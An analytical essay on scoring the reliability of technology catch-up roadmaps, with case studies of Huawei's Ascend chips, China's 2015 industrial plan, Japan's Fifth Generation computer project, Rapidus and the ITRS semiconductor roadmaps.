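# How reliable are companies' and governments' own roadmaps for catching up in technology?

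## What a catch-up roadmap claims and how to score it

In 2015 advisers to the Chinese government projected that domestic chipmakers would hold half of China's chip market by 2020, but *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025) put the country's chip self-sufficiency in 2020 at 16.6 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese company Huawei brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT AI chip by nine months (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*).

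Both plans are catch-up roadmaps, meaning published, dated plans in which a company, an industry body or a state sets out how it will reach or pass the leader in a technology. Each dated, checkable promise in a roadmap is a milestone. People who want to know how fast a capability will spread read these plans closely, because the authors know things about their own factories and budgets that outsiders don't. But the authors also have reasons to skew the dates. Strategic optimism means publishing dates or targets more favourable than the author privately expects, to win money, customers or influence. Strategic pessimism means publishing less favourable ones than the author privately expects, to beat expectations, avoid sanctions or obtain support.

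### Forecast, target, commitment, signal

A late milestone is evidence of bad forecasting only if its date was a forecast, and often it wasn't. *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art*, McConnell's handbook for people who plan software projects, distinguishes estimates, targets and commitments. These categories also work well for chips and supercomputers, but catch-up roadmaps need a fourth, the signal.

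A forecast (McConnell's "estimate") is a prediction of how long something will take. Industry bodies come closest to writing these. Five chip industry associations, from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, sponsored the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003), or ITRS, and printed on its cover that it was for "technology assessment only", without regard to commercial considerations. Its natural readers are equipment makers, materials suppliers and university laboratories, which have to start work years before a factory needs the result. But the ITRS mixes prediction with statements of what the industry needs, and those statements can be correct even if the needs are never met. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in *PML Leadership Prominent Throughout Newly Released ITRS* as a consensus on the industry's technology requirements for the next 15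 years. Spencer and Seidel, two insiders, write in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) that its 1992 American forerunner also set down the "needs" of five successive chip generations.

A target is a desirable objective, but McConnell warns that it may not be achievable, even when it is mandatory. Governments write most of the targets in this field, for the ministries, state funds and company managers who will spend the money. China's 2015 plan had a technical annex, usually called the Green Book, with more than 250 targets. Blaugher and colleagues, staff of a US commission that advises Congress on China, report that 48 academics and over 400 industry figures gave technical input, and that planners generally started from market forecasts. Some numbers were then probably raised to fit political goals, such as 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials. If so, the planners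 themselves would not have considered a near miss a failure.

A commitment is a promise to deliver something defined, at a defined quality, by a certain date. Companies make commitments to customers, who plan their own purchases around them. McConnell points out that a commitment can be more aggressive or more conservative than the estimate behind it, so a company that always keeps its dates may simply be padding them. For example, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote to customers and partners, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) said that the Ascend 950PR chip "will be available" in the first quarter of 2026. For the Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028 and with some specifications still open, he said "the plan is to go to market". The difference may only be a habit of speech, but a scorer should record it at the time.

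A signal is a message to rivals or governments. Announcing a product early can discourage a competitor from building its own, and announcing that a country lags behind can persuade its government to spend more. In the same keynote, Xu compared a planned Huawei system of 8,192 linked chips with two systems that Nvidia, the American market leader, had scheduled for 2026 and 2027, and claimed the advantage over both. Signals can also understate what a company can do. Cooter mentions unconfirmed suggestions that Huawei has deliberately played down its individual chips to avoid US restrictions.

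One speech can contain a commitment for next spring, a hope for three years out and a boast aimed at a competitor, so each milestone has to be classified separately. The most useful test is who can punish the company or government for missing it. A customer can buy elsewhere within the year, but hardly anyone can punish a planning committee a decade later.

### The chip terms the cases need

A chip begins as a die, a small rectangle of silicon carrying billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. Lithography uses light to print the transistor pattern. In practice, the densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and manufacturers cannot sell EUV machines to China. Chinese factories use an older method, deep ultraviolet, and can print denser patterns with it by printing one layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

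A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as "7 nanometres" that once referred to a length on the transistor. Intel acknowledged in 2021 that the names had stopped matching the actual gate length in 1997, and WikiChip Fuse's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* (2021) adds that the same label has meant different things at different manufacturers. Transistor density is a safer measure. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best process in mass production. The Taiwanese leader, TSMC, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

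Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects occur roughly at random across the silicon, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. At an invented rate of one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, a die of 400 square millimetres has no defects about 67 percent of the time ($e^{-0.4}$), and one of 665 square millimetres about 51 percent ($e^{-0.665}$). Those areas are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's 2026 and 2025 flagship chips, respectively, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the shrinkage. High-volume production means making chips in commercial quantities, not prototypes or a first trial run. A process can produce a working chip long before its yield is good enough for that.

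AI chips also need to keep data close to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory dies and connecting the stack to the processor through thousands of short connections. Most leading AI chips depend on HBM, so a company that can make processors but can't get HBM still has a supply problem.

Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations a machine can do per second, and one petaflop is a thousand trillion per second. The figure depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Huawei's Ascend 950 is rated at one petaflop in an eight-bit format and two in a four-bit format. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the on-paper performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The conversion leaves out software and memory, so Epoch AI thinks it probably makes Huawei's chips look better than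 they are.

### Four scores

A roadmap can do well on its dates and badly on everything else, so it gets four separate scores.

The date score asks when each milestone arrived compared with when its author promised it.

The specification score compares what arrived with what the author described. The two figures must use the same unit and number format. Otherwise, the same chip can appear twice as fast when it is scored as when it was announced.

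Roadmaps give less information for scoring volume than for any other score. In 2025 Xu's chip plans included dates and technical figures for four Ascend chips but no production quantities. A year later Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Wang gave neither the number of chips in a supernode nor a breakdown of shipments, so outsiders can't convert the figure into computing power. Dates can also improve while volume falls short. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei brought its dates forward and, on the same day, admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

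The gap to the leader is how far behind the follower is at a given moment, in years or in performance. The gap in years is the time since the leader released its first product that matches the follower's newest one. Using roughly this method, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is about four years behind. If anything, that understates the gap, because Huawei's 2026 chip has only about half the eight-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100.

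A follower can meet every target on its roadmap and still fall further behind. Suppose its chip has a quarter of the leader's performance, and it doubles that performance every two years as promised. If the leader triples its own performance every two years, the gap grows from 4 times to 9 times in four years, even though the follower scores perfectly on dates and specifications. Epoch AI expects a similar but milder outcome for Huawei, a lag of three to four years until at least 2030 even if it delivers its full roadmap.

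### Slip and slip ratio

Slip is the delivery date minus the promised date, negative if the milestone came early. It's easy to read but treats a one-year delay on a one-year promise the same as a one-year delay on a ten-year promise. The slip ratio corrects for that by dividing the time actually taken by the time promised, both counted from publication:

$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{\text{delivered} - \text{published}}{\text{promised} - \text{published}}$$

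Above 1 is late and below 1 is early. Suppose an invented company publishes a roadmap in January 2020 with three milestones.

| Milestone | Promised | Delivered | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | January 2021 | January 2022 | +1 year | 2/1 = 2.0 |
| High-volume production | January 2024 | January 2026 | +2 years | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Second factory | January 2026 | January 2025 | −1 year | 5/6 = 0.83 |

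The prototype has the shorter delay of the two late milestones but the worse ratio. The ratio is usually more useful to a forecaster, who can multiply the horizon of a new promise by it. It is less reliable over short horizons, however. A product promised in three months and delivered in six also scores 2.0, but that is little evidence of how well anyone can plan a decade ahead.

If the company's chip were still not in volume production in January 2027, its final ratio would be unknown, but it would be at least 7/4, or 1.75, and the record should include that lower bound. If the company had reissued the plan in January 2023 with a new date of January 2026, the reissue would count as a new roadmap with a ratio of 1.0, and the original would keep its ratio of 1.5. Moving a target date earlier earns no credit until the product exists, so for now Huawei's earlier date for the 960DT counts only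 as a second promise.

A vague date can decide whether a roadmap scores as late or early. In a speech on 18 September 2025, Xu promised the Ascend 950DT for "the fourth quarter of 2026". The first day of that quarter was about 12.4 months away and the last day about 15.4. A chip delivered 14 months after the speech would therefore score 1.13 (late) measured against the first day, or 0.91 (early) measured against the last. Using the last day of the stated period is fairer, because delivery on any day within the period keeps the promise.

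### Where scoring goes wrong

The easiest way to hit a milestone is to rename an existing technology. When Intel changed its naming scheme in 2021, the process it had called 10nm Enhanced SuperFin, already in volume production, became "Intel 7", as Tom's Hardware's *Intel Process Roadmap Through 2025* reported. Intel had a good reason, since its old labels no longer lined up with its competitors', but anyone scoring by labels would have recorded a new generation on the day of the announcement. New editions of a roadmap also redefine milestones, more quietly. The Green Book was revised in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and Blaugher and colleagues rightly hold China to the 2015 version.

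"Launch" can mean a speech, a first sample, a first customer or a full production line. Spencer and Seidel note that the 1992 roadmap dated its entries by production start-up, but some of the figures described each generation at maturity, so a single column mixed two events that can be years apart. Huawei's 950DT raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed a report that Huawei planned to run the chip in its own cloud service in August, ahead of the fourth-quarter date. Running a chip in its maker's data centre is different from making it available to customers in quantity, so the two events need separate entries.

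Cancelled milestones tend to drop out of the score because they have no delivery date for the formula. If a roadmap has ten milestones, six might arrive with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, while the other four are cancelled. The average of the six is 1.2, which looks respectable. If the four count as later than all the others, the median of all ten is 1.5. The median is the better summary here because it doesn't require inventing dates for cancelled milestones, as long as fewer than half are missing.

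Some roadmap figures were never forecasts, or even targets, including the 50 percent chip figure for 2020. Blaugher and colleagues explain in a footnote that the Green Book gave a baseline scenario for semiconductors and no explicit goals for market share, and that they call the figures goals anyway. The projection was still far too high, but the miss doesn't show that China failed to reach a stated goal. The choice of measure matters as much. The same staff judged that China broadly met its aims in about half of the plan's ten sectors, while the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, went through more than 260 individual targets and found 86 percent of them met. Counting individual targets raises the score when many of them are easy. Evaluators also disagreed about what counted as success in robotics. *Wire China*, a news magazine, scored a success because Chinese factories installed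 so many robots, while the commission's staff scored a miss because Chinese suppliers fell short on market share and local sourcing.

People remember roadmaps that failed at great expense better than those that succeeded, because a successful plan leads to an ordinary product and nobody rereads the roadmap. Chip analysts know China's 2015 plan best for its semiconductor shortfall, yet Blaugher and colleagues found that China met or exceeded most of its key goals in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment and medical products. A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose results serve as the starting estimate for a new one, and a reference class drawn from famous cases will be too pessimistic. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing a roadmap before they know how it turned out or, failing that, by scoring every milestone in it, including the dull ones.

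## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, a committee working for Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for computers that could reason. At the time, engineers grouped computers into generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to increasingly dense chips. MITI called its machine the Fifth Generation Computer because it wanted to go beyond the fourth-generation models its rivals were about to sell.

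The main rival was IBM. Fujitsu and Hitachi sold large computers that ran IBM's software, so they had to follow whenever IBM changed its designs. Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project, recalled that by about 1980 Japanese computer technology had caught up with the best abroad, and officials were discussing whether national projects should take the risk of developing leading technologies instead. His account appears in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, by an American analyst stationed in Tokyo. The plan was to pass IBM with a new kind of computer rather than a faster copy of an IBM machine. The planners also expected the project to give Japan "bargaining power" abroad, according to a passage quoted in the American magazine Creative Computing (1984).

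In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of a list of instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that the mother of a parent is a grandmother, it can derive that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Applying a rule once is roughly one logical inference, and the planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A large problem needs an enormous number of inferences, many of which can run at the same time, so the planners wanted many processors working in parallel.

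### The published goals

The central milestone was a 1,000-processor prototype that could run at between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The committee allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. A logic programming language would form the boundary between hardware and software, and the machine would use stored knowledge to solve problems. In 1982 MITI and the computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work, mostly with young engineers on loan from the companies.

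MITI did not commit to a fixed budget. It negotiated funding with the finance ministry every year, and ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, written for visitors in 1992, explains that funding was to depend on results. We can therefore check how much the project spent, but we cannot score that amount against a budget milestone.

ICOT dropped some of the project's goals before the work began. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran its research centre, said in a 1992 speech that the plans had become "much more modest" by the launch. ICOT had removed a machine-translation system from the list, because nobody could complete a highly intelligent one in ten years and Japanese companies were already developing simpler translators. It had also dropped most of the research on pattern recognition, which another national project had covered for a decade. The speech is in Yamamoto and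 Barron's *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992), along with an evaluation by Kahaner. Both men complained that critics were judging the project against exaggerated expectations, and Kahaner thought the impossible ones were Western. They have a point about the press, since ICOT never undertook to match human translators. But the translation system still counts as a cancelled milestone, because Fuchi himself said that ICOT had taken it off the list.

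### What ICOT had built by 1992

| Goal | Plan of 1981 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 100 to 250 million, depending on the source |
| Processors | 1,000 in one prototype | 512 in the largest machine, 1,056 across five designs |
| Language | A logic language linking hardware and software | Delivered, with an operating system written in it |
| Knowledge processing | Practical systems, originally including translation | Demonstrations only; translation dropped |
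| Completion | March 1992 | Prototype shown in June 1992, project closed in March 1993 |

The highest speed figure comes from ICOT's 1992 demonstration notes, *Parallel Inference System*, which put each processor of the largest machine at 300,000 to 600,000 "reductions" per second and all 512 together at about 250 million. The total is the speed of one processor, a little under 500,000, multiplied by 512, so it assumes that the processors lose no time waiting for one another. The test program also only joined two lists together, which is about as easy as a test can be.

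A reduction in ICOT's language, KL1, is not quite the inference that the planners had in mind in 1981. ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known logic language, but found that it could not run tasks side by side. Prolog can go back and try another rule if the first fails, whereas KL1 commits to one rule. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, the Swedish computer scientist Sten-Åke Tärnlund gave the speed as about 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) and thought that the project had more than reached its target, though he conceded that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". Kahaner was more careful in mid-1992, describing the newest machine as on the verge of 100 million and doubting that it could sustain that speed in a real application. A year later the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and his colleague Howard Shrobe gave 150 million, which they considered within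 the planned range.

The machines reached the bottom of the tenfold target range but at most a quarter of the top speed. Furukawa projected that a machine filling one large cabinet could reach 1 billion LIPS by about 2000, eight years after the original deadline.

ICOT did worse on processors than its own summary suggests. The plan had described a single prototype with a thousand processors. The summary claimed the most powerful symbol processing in the world, "using about 1,000 processors in total", but that total was spread across five models of parallel inference machine. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes as 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 processors, so the largest had about half the planned number.

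The project finished close to schedule, which few research projects of that length do. Counting from October 1981, the ten-year plan allowed about 10.4 years, and ICOT showed the completed prototype after 10.7. That is a slip ratio of 1.02, or 1.10 if we include the extra year that MITI added for evaluation and improvement.

The spending figures also agree when compared in yen. Furukawa listed about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion for 1992, and put the total at about 54 billion. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, which implies 130 yen to the dollar. Kahaner's "over US$300M" for more than 50 billion yen implies a weaker yen rather than lower spending. Ishikawa's figure of around 100 engineers understates the effort because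 it leaves out the companies. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, counted 90 people at ICOT in the tenth year and 500 more at subcontractors. A two-year follow-on project cost a further 2.6 billion yen.

Most of the favourable verdicts from 1992 should be treated with caution. MITI and ICOT were deciding what to do next, and the foreign experts at the evaluation workshop were largely logic programming researchers whose field depended on the answer. Ehud Shapiro, a leading figure in that field, described the workshop with some relish as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two MITI officials, with the "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and ask for more years (Shapiro 1992). The speed figures still hold up, since Feigenbaum and Shrobe's later figure is higher than Tärnlund's.

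### Why the speed stopped mattering

In November 1993 ICOT released a program that translated KL1 into the programming language C, so that KL1 software could run on ordinary computers. Uchida reported speeds of 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). If those tests are comparable with ICOT's earlier ones, a single DEC processor was as fast as 6 to 12 of the specialised ones. About 40 of the DEC workstations would have matched the 150 million LIPS that Feigenbaum and Shrobe credited to the inference machine, again assuming that no speed was lost in coordinating them.

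General-purpose processors had improved faster than any small special-purpose design could. ICOT's processors ran at 10 to 20 million cycles per second, and DEC's at 100 million or more. DEC and Sun could spread the cost of each new design over a large market, while ICOT had only its own laboratories to supply. Several American companies had sold workstations specialised for Lisp, the main American language for AI, but that market collapsed around 1987 as ordinary workstations caught up. ICOT reached its speed milestone with specialised hardware, an approach the leaders had abandoned about five years earlier.

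In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), Evan Tick, an American researcher who had worked at ICOT, acknowledged that the project could look naive for trying to leapfrog processors that were getting faster every year. He also defended its approach on technical grounds. ICOT had worked from the top down, starting from the languages that large reasoning programs need and building hardware for them. Commercial makers worked from the bottom up, connecting ordinary processors and leaving the programming for later. Tick thought the two approaches would eventually meet and that it wasn't clear who would then be better placed. Within two years ICOT was moving its own software to ordinary machines because, as Uchida acknowledged, almost nobody could use software that ran only on the inference machines.

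Customers hadn't asked for the software. In 1992 ICOT showed more than twenty programs, including ones for legal reasoning, protein analysis and circuit design. Feigenbaum and Shrobe noted that none had gone beyond demonstration. They added that the lack of useful applications and the use of a language outside the mainstream had disenchanted the computer makers. When Kahaner and others asked company officials how the project had affected them, the officials repeatedly gave a polite "not much". Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but not that it had shown logic programming to be better than the alternatives. He blamed the artificial setting, in which the people writing the applications were not the people who needed them. After the project closed, an official Japanese committee reached much the same conclusion. It rated the research highly as science but considered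 it too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years.

AI research had also shifted. By 1990 IBM researchers were building translation programs that learned from large collections of text in two languages, without hand-written rules. Later translation systems took the same approach.

ICOT planned each stage of the project at the end of the one before, which gave it two chances to notice problems. By its own account, the new plans reflected what it had achieved so far. Those achievements were real, but a review that also compared its processors with the ones on sale in 1988 would have raised harder questions. *The New York Times*, in a June 1992 article that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, argued that Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability.

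Fuchi expected the results to need another five years to mature, and pointed out that basic research often takes ten or twenty years to reach the market. Uchida counted about 30 researchers who moved from the project to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and Tick considered the training of a generation of computer scientists the project's most overlooked success. But MITI could have trained these scientists without building five kinds of inference machine.

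### The memory-chip project before it

MITI's reputation in 1981 rested partly on an earlier programme that brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba from 1976 to 1980 to develop very-large-scale integration (VLSI) chips, which had far more circuits than those then on sale. The programme cost roughly 70 billion yen, somewhat more than the Fifth Generation project, and the government paid about two-fifths of the VLSI programme's cost.

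The target for memory chips was much easier to specify than the Fifth Generation project's. Each generation of memory chip held four times as much data as the last, so engineers knew what the next product was and how they had to improve their equipment to make it. Customers would buy it from any company that made it reliably and cheaply. In the early 1980s Japanese companies took most of the world market for 64-kilobit memory chips, and later in the decade they sold about four-fifths of all chips of that type.

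How much of this the project caused is still disputed. American chipmakers lobbying for trade protection presented it as proof that the Japanese state had targeted their industry, and MITI had no reason to contradict them about the project's importance. Sceptics reply that the five companies did most of the research in their own laboratories and paid most of the cost. NTT, the national telephone company, was also funding similar work with some of them, and Japanese manufacturers kept building factories through downturns in which American ones cut back. I think the sceptics are right about the market share, because joint research can shorten development but does not build factories. The case for the project is stronger on shared problems such as developing lithography equipment, which no company wanted to solve alone.

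MITI ran the Fifth Generation project with largely the same companies as its memory-chip project, also through a joint institute, but it ended with almost no commercial result. Two cases can't settle the argument, but they make it hard to credit the ministry's method alone for the success in memory chips. The clearest difference is that in memory chips, the leading companies and the customers were already moving in the same direction as MITI.

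### Foreign governments believed the plan

Kahaner remembered that the West had greeted the Fifth Generation with a mixture of derision and panic. The project helped to inspire the US Department of Defense's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983 and paid for chips, computer designs and AI software, including work on self-driving vehicles. The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. A group of American companies also set up a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

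Britain sent a delegation of academics, civil servants and business people to the 1981 conference. Its government then launched the Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and supported research in the same general area, including programs that reason from stored knowledge. The state and industry jointly funded its budget of about £350 million.

These sums are good evidence that outsiders took the plan seriously, but not that they had examined it. American and British computer scientists had wanted more money before 1981, and a Japanese threat helped them to get it. An official who doubted the 1,000-processor machine could still approve the funding, because underestimating Japan looked worse than paying for another research programme. The foreign response was not independent confirmation of the plan, since it was a reaction to the same Tokyo announcement.

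### Rapidus and the 2-nanometre promise

Japan's current plan returns to developing technology that others have already pursued. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded the chipmaker Rapidus in 2022 with the goal of mass-producing chips on a 2-nanometre process in 2027. Rapidus licenses the technology from IBM, which MITI once aimed to overtake. In June 2026 the government added 150 billion yen, bringing its total support to 2.6 trillion yen according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is nearly fifty times what the Fifth Generation project cost, before adjusting for inflation.

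Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025 and had its first working 2-nanometre transistors that July, but it is less certain whether the company can make complete chips. Processors need SRAM, a fast on-chip memory made of very small, densely packed cells, and chipmakers use it as an early test of a new process. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, described memory cells as a considerably greater challenge for the company than single transistors and thought the 2027 date was at risk.

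Rapidus publicly disagreed, with a spokesperson telling EconoTimes on 11 November (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026) that the company was still working towards the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028. Two days later its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said production would start between the end of 2027 and early 2028 (DIGITIMES, *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產*, 2026). A start in February 2028 would therefore meet the company's fiscal 2027 target but fall after the end of calendar 2027.

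In early December, Rapidus delayed part of its production plan. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* that only standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, will meet the original date, probably in limited volumes. High-performance chips for AI data centres, which Rapidus had planned to start making at the same time, will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. An executive attributed the delay to growing customer demands, which have slowed work on the design kit that customers need before they can lay out an AI chip. Faisal adds that the company had missed a summer milestone for working SRAM.

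If the new date holds, the AI chips will be about a year late, counting from the last day of each promised period. TSMC was already making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in steady volume by the summer of 2026, so Rapidus will be roughly two years or more behind it in the products that most customers want. Rapidus also needs those customers to commit to buying in volume, and none of the 60 potential ones that James (2026) counted in July, in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, had done so.

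## The chip industry's shared roadmap, 1992 to 2016

American chipmakers began writing joint roadmaps because they were losing ground to Japan. In 1987, as they were setting up SEMATECH, a research consortium partly funded by the federal government, about 20 planners from its future member companies started a series of workshops on how US factories could become competitive again by 1990 to 1993. In April 1991 a national advisory committee and the White House science office asked nearly 100 specialists whether the country could develop a 0.12-micrometre (120-nanometre) process earlier than forecast. Spencer and Seidel report that the specialists drew up a plan, MicroTech 2000, for gaining about one generation by 2000. People in the industry generally thought they could do it but weren't sure it would pay.

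The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade body, then took over the work. Gordon Moore, Intel's chairman at the time, led its technology committee, and in November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups covered subjects such as lithography, wiring, packaging and factory design. MicroTech 2000 had aimed at a single chip, but the new groups planned five generations over 15 years, to 2007. The SIA now spoke of maintaining American leadership. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) ranks Intel first in the world by revenue in 1993. The 1992 document was therefore the leaders' own schedule and not strictly a catch-up roadmap, but any follower had to plan against it.

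Each edition started from one central table of feature sizes, chip capacities and costs, and every working group then listed what its own field would need to match it. In 1994 nearly 300 people met in Boulder, Colorado, to revise the plan. The organisers assumed that Moore's law, which they took to mean a fourfold increase in complexity every three years, would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but they could not agree on how the pace would slow, so the organisers kept the assumption.

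In April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join its roadmap effort, and the first full International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared in 1999. Complete editions followed in odd years, with corrected tables in even ones. For the 2001 ITRS, 839 volunteers served on the working groups. More than half worked for chipmakers and about a fifth for suppliers of equipment and materials, so the people choosing the roadmap's dates came from both the companies that would buy new machines and those that would have to build them.

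The tables also showed how confident the groups were. White cells meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody did. Engineers called the point where red took over the "red brick wall". In 1999 they thought it might block further shrinking by 2005, and two years later they brought the date forward to 2003. A red cell didn't show whether the industry would reach the number late or never. The 2001 editors warned readers not to ignore the colours and treat every number as certain. By 2009 they insisted that red numbers were only warnings, not targets, which makes red cells hard to score as forecasts.

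### Feature sizes arrived early

These roadmaps came to define feature size as half the distance from one metal line to the next in a memory chip. The ITRS dated a generation from the year when the first two companies were producing it. In 2001 that meant the first company was shipping more than 10,000 chips a month and a second started within three months. The next table compares the 1992 dates with the 2001 edition's own list of production years and with dates from the 2009 ITRS, which drew on surveys of manufacturers. The 2009 edition dated the 250-nanometre generation to 1998 and the 90-nanometre one to 2004, with two years between generations.

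| Feature size | 1992 roadmap | Produced (2001 record) | Slip ratio | Produced (2009 record) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 µm | 1998 | 1997 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1998 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 0.18 µm | 2001 | 1999 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 2000 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| 0.12 µm (sold as 0.13) | 2004 | 2001 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 2002 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| 0.10 µm (sold as 0.09) | 2007 | after publication | – | 2004 | 12/15 = 0.80 |

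The 1992 planners gave the industry nine years to reach 0.18 micrometres. If production began in 1999, it took seven years, a slip of minus two years and a slip ratio of about 0.78. If it began in 2000, it took eight years, and the ratio is 0.89. The two records of production dates differ by a year throughout, but in both the industry got further ahead of the plan with each generation.

MicroTech 2000 was faster than the schedule the industry published, and it turned out to be the better forecast. It called for 0.25 micrometres in 1996, 0.18 in 1998 and 0.12 in 2000, and according to the 2001 record each arrived one year late. The 0.18 micrometre generation therefore took eight years instead of the planned seven, a ratio of 1.14. The comparison is loose, because MicroTech 2000 covered early production of one demanding memory chip.

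The same 1992 table was much less accurate about the products companies would make with the smaller features. It listed a 16-gigabit memory chip of 1,000 square millimetres for 2007. In 2009, according to that year's ITRS, memory makers were still producing 2-gigabit chips of only 61 square millimetres. They were packing about twice as many bits into each square millimetre as the 1992 planners had expected, but customers wanted small, cheap chips. The table therefore greatly overestimated capacity and underestimated density.

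### Racing a public date

According to the 2001 ITRS, the early arrivals happened because companies often treated its central table as a set of targets to achieve "ahead of schedule" if they wanted to lead the industry. A chipmaker that beat the published date by a year could sell denser, cheaper chips for that year, instead of the tie with its rivals it could expect from meeting the date. Because the ITRS counted only the first two companies to reach production, its dates tracked the industry's leaders.

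The race shortened the time between chip generations. In the 1980s memory makers introduced a new generation every three years, and makers of logic chips, such as processors, followed. In the 1990s the logic makers moved to a two-year pace and the memory makers quickly caught up, according to the 2013 ITRS. Each generation shrinks features to about 0.7 times their previous size, which halves the area of a circuit, so getting from 0.35 to about 0.12 micrometres takes three generations. Starting in 1995, chipmakers would get there in 2004 at the old pace and in 2001 at the new one, which matches the three-year lead in the table.

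The planners kept expecting the old pace to return. Gargini, in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, acknowledged the change to two-year steps, yet the 2001 edition had projected three-year steps to 2016. This looks like a simple extension of the familiar pace, so strategic pessimism isn't needed to explain it. But the working groups probably leaned towards caution. According to the 2001 edition, its central table was there partly to counter the groups' tendency to become conservative. Chipmakers also had little reason to tell competitors in the same room that they expected to be early.

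After 2001, whether the industry beat the roadmap depends on the measure. That year's edition put the 45-nanometre generation in 2010, and in 2009 the committee still expected memory chips to reach it in 2010, which would be a slip ratio of 1.0. Yet Intel had been selling processors labelled "45 nanometre" since late 2007. In 2009 the editors avoided the term "technology node" altogether, complaining about press releases that announced an acceleration without defining it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) says the industry usually beat the ITRS dates, but some of that lead comes from how companies labelled their chips. Labels don't explain the lead of the 1990s, because both records above use the ITRS's own measure.

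The 1992 roadmap scheduled 0.18-micrometre chips for 2001, but the leading companies were making them two years earlier. A government that built a factory to that schedule would have met its target date and still been one generation behind.

### Four forecasts that were too optimistic

| Item | Edition | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | 2001 | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | About 4 GHz, a seventh of the forecast |
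| Low-k insulators | 2001 | Falling through a range of about 3 to 2 | About 2.5 in the mid-2010s |
| EUV lithography | 2001 | New method needed from 2010 | Volume production in 2019; ratio 18/9 = 2.0 |
| EUV lithography | 2009 | Leading candidate for 2013 | Volume production in 2019; ratio 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2001 | High volume around 2013 | Never; ratio at least 25/12 = 2.1 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2009 | Production from 2014–2016 | Never; ratio at least 17/7 = 2.4 |

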